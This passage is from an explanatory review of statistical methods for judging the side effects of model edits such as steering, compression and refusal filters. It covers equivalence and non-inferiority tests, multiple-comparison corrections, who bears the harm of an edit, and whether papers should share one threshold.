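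These sizes give a non-inferiority test an 80% chance of passing if the true loss is zero. Singh presents them as sizes for an equivalence test, which must also rule out a gain larger than the margin. At these sizes, an equivalence test would pass only about 60% of the time, and raising that to 80% would take about 3,000 questions for the 2-point margin. A non-inferiority test is enough for accuracy, where gains are welcome, but evaluators need an equivalence test for a chatbot's political opinions, where a shift in either direction is a side effect.

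A model's answers can change even when there is a proven limit on the average loss. In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons that Singh collected, the compressed and original models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

Evaluators can also calculate the smallest loss that a test is likely to detect. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula that relates the size of a difference to the number of questions. For a paired test with an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% level, the smallest detectable loss is about $2.8\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the fraction of answers that changed and $n$ is the number of questions. *How Far Can You Steer?* used only 64 GSM8K questions, so if 20% of the answers changed, an edit would have to lower accuracy by about 16 points before the test would reliably detect it. This helps explain why only 14 of the 56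 individual losses were clear, although the average loss was 10 points. More questions won't help if the score changes between runs, as TPP did in Chanin's audit.

### Correcting for many comparisons

If an edit does nothing, an evaluator who tests 20 independent abilities at the 5% level still has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Holm's correction reduces this risk by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Ong and colleagues instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the effects they report.

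Both corrections make real damage harder to detect, so finding no significant damage after a correction is even weaker evidence of safety than finding none without one.

Non-inferiority tests need no correction for multiple comparisons if an edit must pass all 11 to be called acceptable. An edit that exceeds the margin on one ability has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing all 11. But harmless edits often fail at least one test. If a harmless edit has an 80% chance of passing each test and the results are independent, it passes all 11 only 9% of the time. Evaluators who want to protect many abilities therefore need larger tests.

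They do need a correction if they make a separate claim for each comparison, or if they try many edits and keep one that passes. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tests whether compressed models solve nearly as many of 542 programming tasks as the top version of the same size, allowing a shortfall of up to 3 points. After Holm's correction over four model sizes, the p-value was below 0.001 for one size and 0.051 for two others, so the claim narrowly failed for those two.

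Rankings of editing methods also need a correction for multiple comparisons. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed a ranking of nine models by MMLU accuracy and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant after correction for all 36 pairs. Ranking the 23 methods in SteerScope would involve 253 pairs. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that such rankings are reliable only if the analysis accounts for both the pairing of results by question and the number of comparisons.

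### Who bears the harm

In a research experiment, no user depends on the edited model's answers, so severe damage can be acceptable. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), a study of how models resist steering, deliberately sets the steering strength for each latent so that a model's first attempt at an answer scores about 30 out of 100. Weaker edits have hardly any effect, and stronger ones produce nonsense. But side effects can still invalidate an experiment's conclusion, for instance if an edit meant to remove only "necktie" also weakens "beard".

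With a deployed filter, the harm falls mostly on people who gain little from the edit. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests a day, 100 of them dangerous, and an edit raises the number of dangerous requests it refuses from 50 to 90. If the edit also lowers accuracy on the other requests by 1 point, it causes about 10,000 more wrong answers a day, or 250 for every extra refusal. That might be acceptable for blocking weapon instructions, but not for blocking rude jokes. The harm may also differ between groups of users. In SteerScope, many edits made answers less relevant in other languages than in English, so a limit on the average harm could leave some users with far worse service. The operator should also set a limit for each group.

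A clinician who corrects one finding on an X-ray edits the activations for a single patient. The edit's effect on other images doesn't matter, but any error affects that patient. Suppose that in 100 such corrections, 12 diagnoses go from wrong to right and 4 go from right to wrong. Accuracy rises by 8 points, but the edit gives four patients a wrong diagnosis. The limit should therefore apply to the share of diagnoses that go from right to wrong, not to the average gain. The clinician can also check the case directly if the software shows the old and new predictions and every other finding that changed.

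### For and against one common threshold

A shared limit would make papers easier to compare. It also prevents researchers from seeing their results first and then picking the limit that favours their method. Later work can also build on earlier results, as *AbsTopK* did with the limit from *SAEBench*.

The same drop in accuracy can mean very different things. A loss of 2 percentage points doubles the errors of a model that starts at 98% accuracy, but adds only 4% to the errors of one that starts at 50%. On questions with four options, a fall from 30% to 28% removes two fifths of the model's advantage over guessing. A common threshold would also encourage researchers to protect the abilities measured by the official tests at the expense of others, and a tiny difference near the limit could turn a pass into a failure.

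A common threshold is easiest to justify for reporting results. Papers could all report each method's efficacy at losses of 1 and 3 points on the same large tests, along with the full trade-off curve. This would make methods comparable without requiring a clinician and a chatbot operator to accept the same amount of damage.
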